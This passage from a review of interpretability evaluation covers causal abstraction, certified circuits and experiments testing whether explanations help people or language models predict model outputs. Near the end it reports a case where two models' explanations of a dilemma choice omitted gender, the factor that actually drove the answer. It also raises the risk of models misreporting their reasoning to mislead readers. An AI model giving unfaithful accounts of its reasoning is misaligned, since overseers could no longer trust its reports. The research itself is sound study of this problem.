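Interchange interventions require a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network. In the two-unit example, each variable corresponded to one unit, but networks often spread information over many units, so researchers let the map transform a whole layer before picking out the variables. They usually restrict the map to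 linear transformations, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the restriction matters. If the map may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that gives the right answers matches any network that does so, provided that:

- the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as texts and digital images do
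- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- for every possible output, each layer has some activations that lead to it
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

The second condition means a layer's activations always identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. The third condition means the map can then produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The map ends up computing the algorithm itself, so a perfect match is no evidence that the network does. A network that had learned the lender's rule could match both an algorithm that checks income first and one that checks savings first.

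The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The proposed algorithm determines which person is giving and then names the other. Only the larger models learned this task. Yet with a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, although those models could not do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start of training.

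Two results suggested that a careful researcher could catch such false matches. Linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely, approaching a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The complicated map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. A map that works on new names is therefore better evidence than one tested only on familiar names.

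The theorem doesn't refute explanations found with linear maps. But a high score supports such an explanation only if the network stores the relevant information linearly. Other researchers have strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them to favour linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify this preference.

### Whether there has to be one right account

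Some researchers do not see the number of explanations as a problem. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

This view has already played a part in a dispute over interchange interventions. Makelov and colleagues warned that replacing activations can activate a route the network does not normally use, giving a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model.

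That is a good defence of the explanation's usefulness, but it changes what the explanation shows. Predicting and controlling a network satisfies the response definition, if that definition is widened to include changes to inner parts, but two conflicting accounts of the same steps cannot both satisfy the understanding definition. The difference can matter in practice, because someone who accepted the failed reading of the two-unit network would predict its output correctly for every input but make mistakes when editing *h*<sub>2</sub>.

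By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network has a unique underlying explanation, which researchers should try to recover. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations layer by layer. This distinction would separate the lender's rule from the lookup table, as the understanding definition requires. But even if a unique explanation exists, researchers need evidence to identify it, and the standard tests did not provide that evidence in Méloux and colleagues' networks.

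### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

Tests of a circuit usually compare it with the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a guarantee. Let *G* be the full network, *C* a circuit within it, and α a fixed set of values for everything outside the circuit. The circuit is input-robust over a region *Z*, with tolerance δ, if

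‖*f*<sub>C</sub>(*z* | outside = α) − *f*<sub>G</sub>(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every input *z* in *Z*

The circuit's output must stay within δ of the full network's output for every input in the region. The region might contain every image that differs only slightly from one of a given set of photographs.

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, the kind of program that certifies robustness, to bound the difference between the two outputs. Their search starts with the full network and considers its parts one at a time, removing a part only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee without it.

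They compared this with a search that checked the same tolerance only on sampled inputs. All the certified circuits met the standard throughout the region. The table shows how many of the circuits found by sampling also met it, along with the average size of the circuits and the average time to find them.

| Images | Sampled circuits that met the standard | Parts in circuit (sampled / certified) | Seconds (sampled / certified) |
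|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so the method's main drawback is computing time, which limits it to small image classifiers for now. The low rates for sampled circuits are also a reason for caution about ordinary circuit discovery, because a circuit can agree with the network on every image a researcher tries and still disagree on images that are almost identical.

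Fixing the activations outside the circuit at α, often zero, can create combinations that never occur in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. It requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance on a given set of inputs while the activations outside it take any values that inputs from the region could produce. Circuits found by setting the outside activations to zero met this standard in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset.

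Like a robustness certificate for a whole model, input robustness is a statement about outputs over a range of inputs. Although the circuit consists of real parts of the network, the guarantee does not establish that the network normally gets its answer through those parts. Hadad and colleagues give an example, which they use to compare ideas of a minimal circuit, of a model that has inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and combines six parts by XOR. Its output always equals *x*<sub>2</sub>. One part carries *x*<sub>2</sub>, so that part alone is a circuit that matches the model on every possible input. Another circuit has two parts, one carrying *x*<sub>1</sub> and one carrying *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>. It also matches the model on every possible input, but it reconstructs *x*<sub>2</sub> from the two parts instead of passing it on directly.

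### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Researchers usually find a circuit using a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. If they swap a few photographs for others that are just as good, they may get a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee against this instability.

Their method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part of the network goes into the certified circuit if the runs include it often enough to show, with high confidence, that its chance of inclusion exceeds a threshold τ. The method certifies a part as outside the circuit if its chance of exclusion exceeds τ. In all other cases it makes no decision, and leaves the part out. If each example has a probability *p* of deletion, the certified decisions stay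 the same after any *r* additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. With more examples, they could delete a larger share and obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes. The guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

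The method only requires running a circuit-finding algorithm many times, so it works on much larger networks than exact verification does. Anani and colleagues applied it to ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, two standard image classifiers, and to the language model GPT-2 Small. On three language tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the circuits found by the ordinary algorithm and were just as accurate.

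The results for images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified circuits in ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a harder set of photographs, the figures were 94%, 60% and 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Also, a circuit that is right on 94% of the harder images is a poor description of how the full network processes them, since the full network is right on only 7%.

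A similar doubt applies to the parts that the method leaves out. The certified circuit for digital watches kept units that respond to watch faces and dials, and dropped units that respond to hands and wrists. The circuit may well detect watches better as a result, but if the full network relies partly on wrists to recognise watches, a person who studied only the circuit would misunderstand how the network decides. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model.

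### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

The guarantees described so far do not establish whether a researcher's interpretation of a circuit is correct. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests interpretations by using them to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy.

The models in this work were transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each had a single layer containing only attention, and its task was to find the largest of several numbers. One way to prove how accurate such a model is is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 16,777,216 runs. If a researcher can show that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, the proof might need to consider the numbers only two at a time, which gives 4,096 pairs.

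The researchers wrote several proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allowed shorter proofs. They could also grade an interpretation by how close the proven accuracy came to the real accuracy. If the interpretation is wrong, the proof has to allow for large errors, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

This comes closer to testing the understanding definition than the other guarantees do, because a false account of the mechanism makes the proof measurably worse. But the method has not gone beyond very small models. A real network never follows a simple account exactly, and its many small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these allowances add up. The researchers identify this as a key obstacle and acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to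 qualitatively new insights about the models.

| | Held fixed | Varies | Guarantee | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues (input robustness) | Network, circuit, values outside the circuit | Input, within a region | Circuit's output stays close to the network's | Small image classifiers |
| Anani and colleagues | Network, circuit-finding method | Examples, up to *r* changes | Certified parts stay in or out of the circuit | ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, GPT-2 Small |
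| *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* | Network, task | Input; understanding used in the proof | Accuracy is at least a stated figure | One-layer transformers |

### Guarantees without a person

None of these guarantees requires anyone to understand the circuit. A verifier can certify a circuit that no one has looked at, and a computer can check a long proof as easily as a short one. Hadad and colleagues follow the common convention of treating smaller circuits as more interpretable, but they did not test this on people. A circuit with 19 image filters may still be hard to understand if nobody knows what the filters respond to.

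Barez and colleagues accordingly treat human interpretability as a separate dimension from causal validity, which covers whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and specific to a behaviour. One of their proposed measures is how much an explanation improves forward simulation:

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation)

If people correctly predict a model's outputs for new inputs 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with one, the explanation scores 0.15. Barez and colleagues note that such studies are expensive and that the choice of participants matters, since an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to a doctor.

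## Experiments with people: does an explanation make their predictions correct?

Several research groups have asked people to predict a model's outputs, shown them explanations, and checked whether their predictions improved. Most of the explanations made little difference, and one that people rated highly made their predictions worse.

### How a simulation test works

Much of this work follows the design in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In their forward test, participants study 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction, and then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

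In their counterfactual test, participants predict the output for an altered version of an input, once without an explanation of the original output and once with one. In both tests, the researchers credit any gain in accuracy to the explanations.

Without explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants made correct predictions about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% of the time on tables of personal data. These scores are the baseline. If a study reported only a final score of 71%, readers might credit the explanations with what people had learned from the examples or guessed by common sense.

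People can often predict a model's output using common sense alone. The model that classified film reviews was right about 81% of the time, so someone who could always tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one would predict about 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces this strategy's accuracy to 50%. They also balanced the two possible outputs so that participants couldn't do well by always giving the more common one, such as "approve" for the lender's program.

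Participants also had to make a prediction for every input. Otherwise, an explanation that applied to only a few inputs could look very effective, because people would skip all the others.

A remaining weakness of the forward test is that participants see the 16 examples twice, so some of the gain may come from the second look. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, adapted the design and acknowledge that growing familiarity could affect the results. They point out that the comparison between explanation methods is still fair, because every group gets the same second look. A separate group that never sees explanations would address this more directly.

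### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can improve predictions just by revealing the output. LIME's explanations, for example, can include the probability that the model gave to each answer. If participants see these probabilities for the same input whose output they have to predict, they can read off the answer without learning anything that would help them with other inputs. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explanation and prediction.

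Their own forward test avoids this by explaining only the 16 examples. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original input, whose output participants already know. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, likewise withheld explanations whenever participants made predictions.

Leakage can be less obvious than a printed probability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of human participants and replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0". A dummy explanation that only linked each label to its real name, such as "surgeon", produced higher scores than any of the genuine methods in the comparison, although it contained no information about how the model decided.

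### Few explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists a few features with weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the output. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output. Prototype shows a similar known case and comes from a separate model that classifies by similarity. Composite combines all four.

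The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The text and tabular columns split the responses by type of data, and the other two columns split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
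| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on tables (*p* = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). Even if no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would have *p* < 0.05 by chance, so two significant results are weak evidence. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on tables runs from about 2 to 20 points, and several other intervals include gains of more than 10 points.

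One of the failures involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model judged to be positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's output changed to negative. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 participants predicted this change.

Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely, which didn't help predict the output once the word was gone. LIME listed all three altered words, but its weights were too small for anyone to expect the output to change. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations must distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

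### Feeling that one understands

Researchers still ask people whether they understand a model, which takes much less work than testing them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, studies perceived understanding and perceived trust. It also cites an earlier study in which people with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in explanations that contained numbers.

Hase and Bansal asked their participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted correct answers in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is consistent with either no relationship or a modest one. Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants'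 predictions.

Schoenegger and colleagues found a much sharper contrast when they asked 36 students with a background in computer science to predict the outputs of programs that detect text written by ChatGPT. Participants who saw LIME explanations gave them the best ratings on all three questions, including whether they now better understood how the detector worked. But their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (*p* = 0.006). SHAP and Anchor received lower ratings and did not significantly change accuracy.

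LIME may have been popular because it showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word. The words it showed may also have been the wrong ones. In a separate check, the researchers mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT into single documents, then tested whether the highest-scoring word came from the kind of text the detector had reported. LIME did no better than random scores. Participants who relied on its words could easily have learned false cues and felt better informed as a result.

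A rating is still the right measure of whether people will accept an explanation, but someone who has learned a false cue may be just as satisfied as someone who has learned a true one.

### People who could change an output but not predict it

Arora and colleagues thought that earlier participants might have failed because they could not experiment with the model. They let 173 people edit hotel reviews and watch the output change as they typed. The models classified the reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, compared with almost 90% for the models, so participants could not rely on common sense.

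Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then tried to edit the text to make the model less confident in that output without changing the experience the review described. During training, some groups saw highlights showing which words had influenced the model, while control groups saw none. No group saw highlights on the test reviews. Participants saw the model's output for about 225 different texts on average.

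One of the models was linear, with a weight for each word. Participants who saw the weights as highlights predicted its outputs correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both groups did little better than random guessing. The other model was based on BERT, and no explanation significantly improved predictions of its outputs either.

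The results were different when people edited reviews to change the model's output. For BERT, the most effective explanation came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate it. They highlighted words according to the linear model's weights and listed the 20 words it most strongly associated with each kind of review. In the test, people who had trained with these highlights and lists changed BERT's output on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the control group. But they predicted its outputs no better than the control group (55.7% correct, against 57.1%).

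A person needs to know only a few words that push the model one way or the other to change its output, but has to weigh up the whole review to predict it. The editing task is also closer to the response definition than predicting outputs for new reviews is. A researcher who had measured only prediction would have concluded that the explanation was useless.

These participants had learned from a linear imitation of the BERT model, which agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews but computed its outputs differently. The result is therefore not evidence that they understood how BERT decides.

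### People who had the formula and still predicted badly

Failing to predict a model's output also doesn't prove that someone misunderstands the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 3,800 participants in total. Participants used a linear model to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. The model had either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

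The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed between the main groups.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what a model would predict for each apartment. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model came closest to its predictions. That model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember. In a pilot study, people who had seen this model began to give prices close to its predictions even before they saw those predictions.

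Participants who saw all eight weights made the worst guesses, even worse than those who saw no weights. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. The screen showed the model's entire mechanism, so these participants could have worked out every prediction exactly with a calculator and enough time, but the complete description seems to have overwhelmed them.

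Whether the participants understood the model depends on what understanding requires. By Henk de Regt's standard, a person need only be able to anticipate consequences without a full calculation. A participant who knew that another bathroom would add $350,000 to the price would meet that standard and could predict the effect of that change exactly, even if they guessed the total price badly. The experiment tested guesses of the total price, so it may have underestimated what people knew.

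### Clear models and missed errors

People often want to understand a model so that they can overrule it when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with a 726-square-foot apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they weighted bathrooms so heavily.

Participants who saw the weights corrected this error less than the others did. Those who didn't see the weights tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would take the strange layout into account, but their own estimates of the price were more sensible. Catching an error is therefore a poor test of whether someone understands a model. The version published in 2021 adds that people can notice and correct a mistake without knowing why the model made it.

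The effect also depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors. The researchers suspected that the weights had earlier distracted people from the odd layout and that people had stuck too closely to their guesses about the model's prediction.

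The 800 people in the fourth experiment did not make those guesses. Those who saw the weights still corrected the errors less, so sticking to an earlier guess cannot be the whole explanation. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination of rooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

The weights contained the information needed to foresee the error, since the researchers used them to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the strange apartments accordingly. But the researchers were experts looking for a weakness, while the participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another. The experiments used one kind of model and one kind of task, so doctors or loan officers who knew their field might do better.

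### Language models that explain their own answers

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which people may find easier to use than weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The volunteers then repeated the task after also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

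With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. So the explanations made people much more confident that they could predict the model but hardly improved their predictions. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and uneven. Accuracy rose most, by 6 percentage points, when the follow-up question added background facts. It stayed the same or fell slightly on follow-ups written by two of the three language models they used.

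According to their notes, many volunteers assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer to a similar question, a rule of thumb that the study's instructions had mentioned. This rule often works. When the follow-up only replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people were right 82% of the time before they saw any explanation, a score they could get without knowing how a language model works.

The rule of thumb is less useful when the follow-up reverses a condition, for example by asking what would happen if a country had a president instead of a king. On these questions, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. Some volunteers noted that the explanation did not cover the condition that had changed. In other cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. When an explanation compared mail carriers with people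 in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would also consider police work dangerous.

A score in a simulation test therefore depends heavily on which changes the researchers choose. If most of the follow-up questions had been close to the originals, the volunteers would have seemed to understand GPT-4 quite well.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two other language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and found much larger gains. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the human volunteers had to choose yes or no.

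In one typical case, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%, so much of the gain came from answering more often. GPT-3.5 might have got many of the extra questions right without an explanation if it had been forced to guess. On the questions that people also answered, their predictions matched GPT-3.5's only about 60% of the time.

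### Asking about the steps themselves

Researchers can test understanding in ways other than asking for predictions. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes three kinds of question they use: questions of fact, requests for a prediction, and requests to explain something in one's own words. According to the paper, multiple-choice answers can make people seem to understand more than they do, because they may recognise an answer they could not have produced, or guess it.

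In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people about a model's process instead of its outputs. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The researchers took such texts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one.

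Eighty people read a sentence and four earlier ones, and chose which of the four it depended on. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and none of them reached 50%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a scientific education or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3.

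This is stronger evidence about the understanding definition than a test of predicted outputs, because the questions are directly about links between steps. But a link here means that removing one sentence changes what the model writes later. In one problem about a runner, the sentence in question was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model went on to write something else. Most readers would probably connect the sentence with an earlier one that gave the same distance.

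Deleting the earlier mention of 60 metres made no difference, perhaps because the distance was also in the problem, which would be another case of overdetermination. A participant who chose the earlier mention may have correctly identified one of two places where the model could find the number, but the answer would still count as wrong.

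## Experiments with a language model as the reader

Testing explanations on people takes time and money. In Hong and Roth's study, volunteers testing GPT-4's explanations made about 1,400 predictions, whereas a later comparison of 18 language models involved 126,000 cases. Researchers therefore often give the explanations to a second language model, called a predictor or simulator, and measure whether its predictions improve.

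Both definitions of interpretability concern what a person can understand or predict, so a good score means something different when the reader is a language model. If a second model predicts the first model's outputs better after reading an explanation, the explanation contains useful information about those outputs, but a person might not be able to find or use it.

### From human readers to model readers

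*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that most of this work builds on. The test is whether a model's written explanation of one answer lets a reader predict its answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 wrote that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

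Chen and colleagues measured precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, counting only questions that the explanation settles. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions. The explanation "humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it applies to more varied questions.

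On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%. Precision barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers predicted without the explanations, so common sense may account for some of that precision.

Each explanation needed several related questions, and three people judged each question. To see whether GPT-4 could replace them, Chen and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.50 between people and 0.49 between people and GPT-4. On a second task, about which of two replies a model would prefer, it was 0.27 and 0.30. People therefore agreed with GPT-4 about as closely as they agreed with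 one another, though they did not agree with one another very closely.

That result comes from a narrow task, in which the reader decides whether an explanation logically implies an answer. It does not show that explanations help people and models equally when they can use everything they know. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped language models far more than they helped the volunteers, though the conditions differed slightly.

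A language model can also use explanations too detailed for a person to use, such as the eight weights in the apartment-pricing experiments or, in Chen and colleagues' extreme case, all of a network's raw weights.

Some automated readers are more like the explained model than like a person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a reader with the same architecture as the model, gives it the most important parts of each input, and subtracts from its accuracy that of a similar reader trained without them. It uses the difference to approximate how useful the explanations would be to people. A reader can also score well without using the explanation as intended, as Poché and colleagues found with their dummy explanation that only translated the labels.

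### How much explanations help other models predict

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models. They included the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which were among the strongest available at the time, and smaller open models.

Earlier tests of faithfulness often planted a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If the cue changed the model's answer but the explanation did not mention it, the explanation was unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues point out that the strongest models now often ignore such cues, so the test has little to detect. Anthropic stopped using the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

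Their own test uses real records from seven datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, and bank marketing. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. In a typical question, the model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.

For each record, Mayne and colleagues found another in the same data that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Using existing records avoids the impossible patients that an earlier method produced by altering the text. They selected 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets.

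Five smaller models served as predictors. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicted the model's new answer. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If *A* is the predictors' average accuracy, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

Suppose explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%. The predictors were wrong 30% of the time without them, so the explanations remove a third of the errors, and the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or one third. A rise from 90% to 93.3% would give the same score. Explanations that led to perfect predictions would score 1, those that left accuracy unchanged would score 0, and those that lowered it would score less than 0.

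Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors on average. The NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also a small model. Larger Qwen 3 models did better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Misled all five predictors |
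|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

An NSG of 100% was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting the most likely answer would have yielded an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

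The score also depends on the predictor. The weakest predictor's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while the strongest predictor's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. The same explanations therefore score about 34% with the weakest predictor and 23% with the strongest under the formula. They might help a person more or less than they help either predictor.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to overpredict changes in the answer. When the input changed but the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues conclude that accuracy with explanations is the better guide to faithfulness. But any text that led the predictors to predict fewer changes might have raised their scores, even if it did not describe how the model weighs the evidence.

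### What an average gain leaves out

One misleading explanation concerned a self-driving car that could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. A reader would expect it to continue straight whichever group was in its path. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved and hit the men. Its explanations never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on this question.

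The wider pattern does not suggest that models are hiding a bias, although this example does. When models predicted income, the explanations were more likely to mislead if the changed record differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect the difficulty of describing how a model uses complicated, relevant information.

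Results also varied between datasets. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the NSG on the dilemmas was −30%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. Someone who knew only that model's overall score of 34% would wrongly trust its explanations on the dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough for safety-critical uses that need a worst-case guarantee. They also tested models that had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning. A model with such a reason might write explanations that help readers on routine questions but mislead them on the few that matter.

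### Quoted evidence and written reasoning

Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared different kinds of explanation using 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. Three open models answered both questions in each pair, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to one question after seeing that model's answer to the other.

Some explanations were feature attributions put into words. An attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which ones most influenced the answer, and a template then turned the result into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Another version listed single words instead of sentences. In a third, a language model rewrote the attribution as fluent prose.

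The models wrote the other explanations themselves. Each was either a justification written after the answer or a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
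| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

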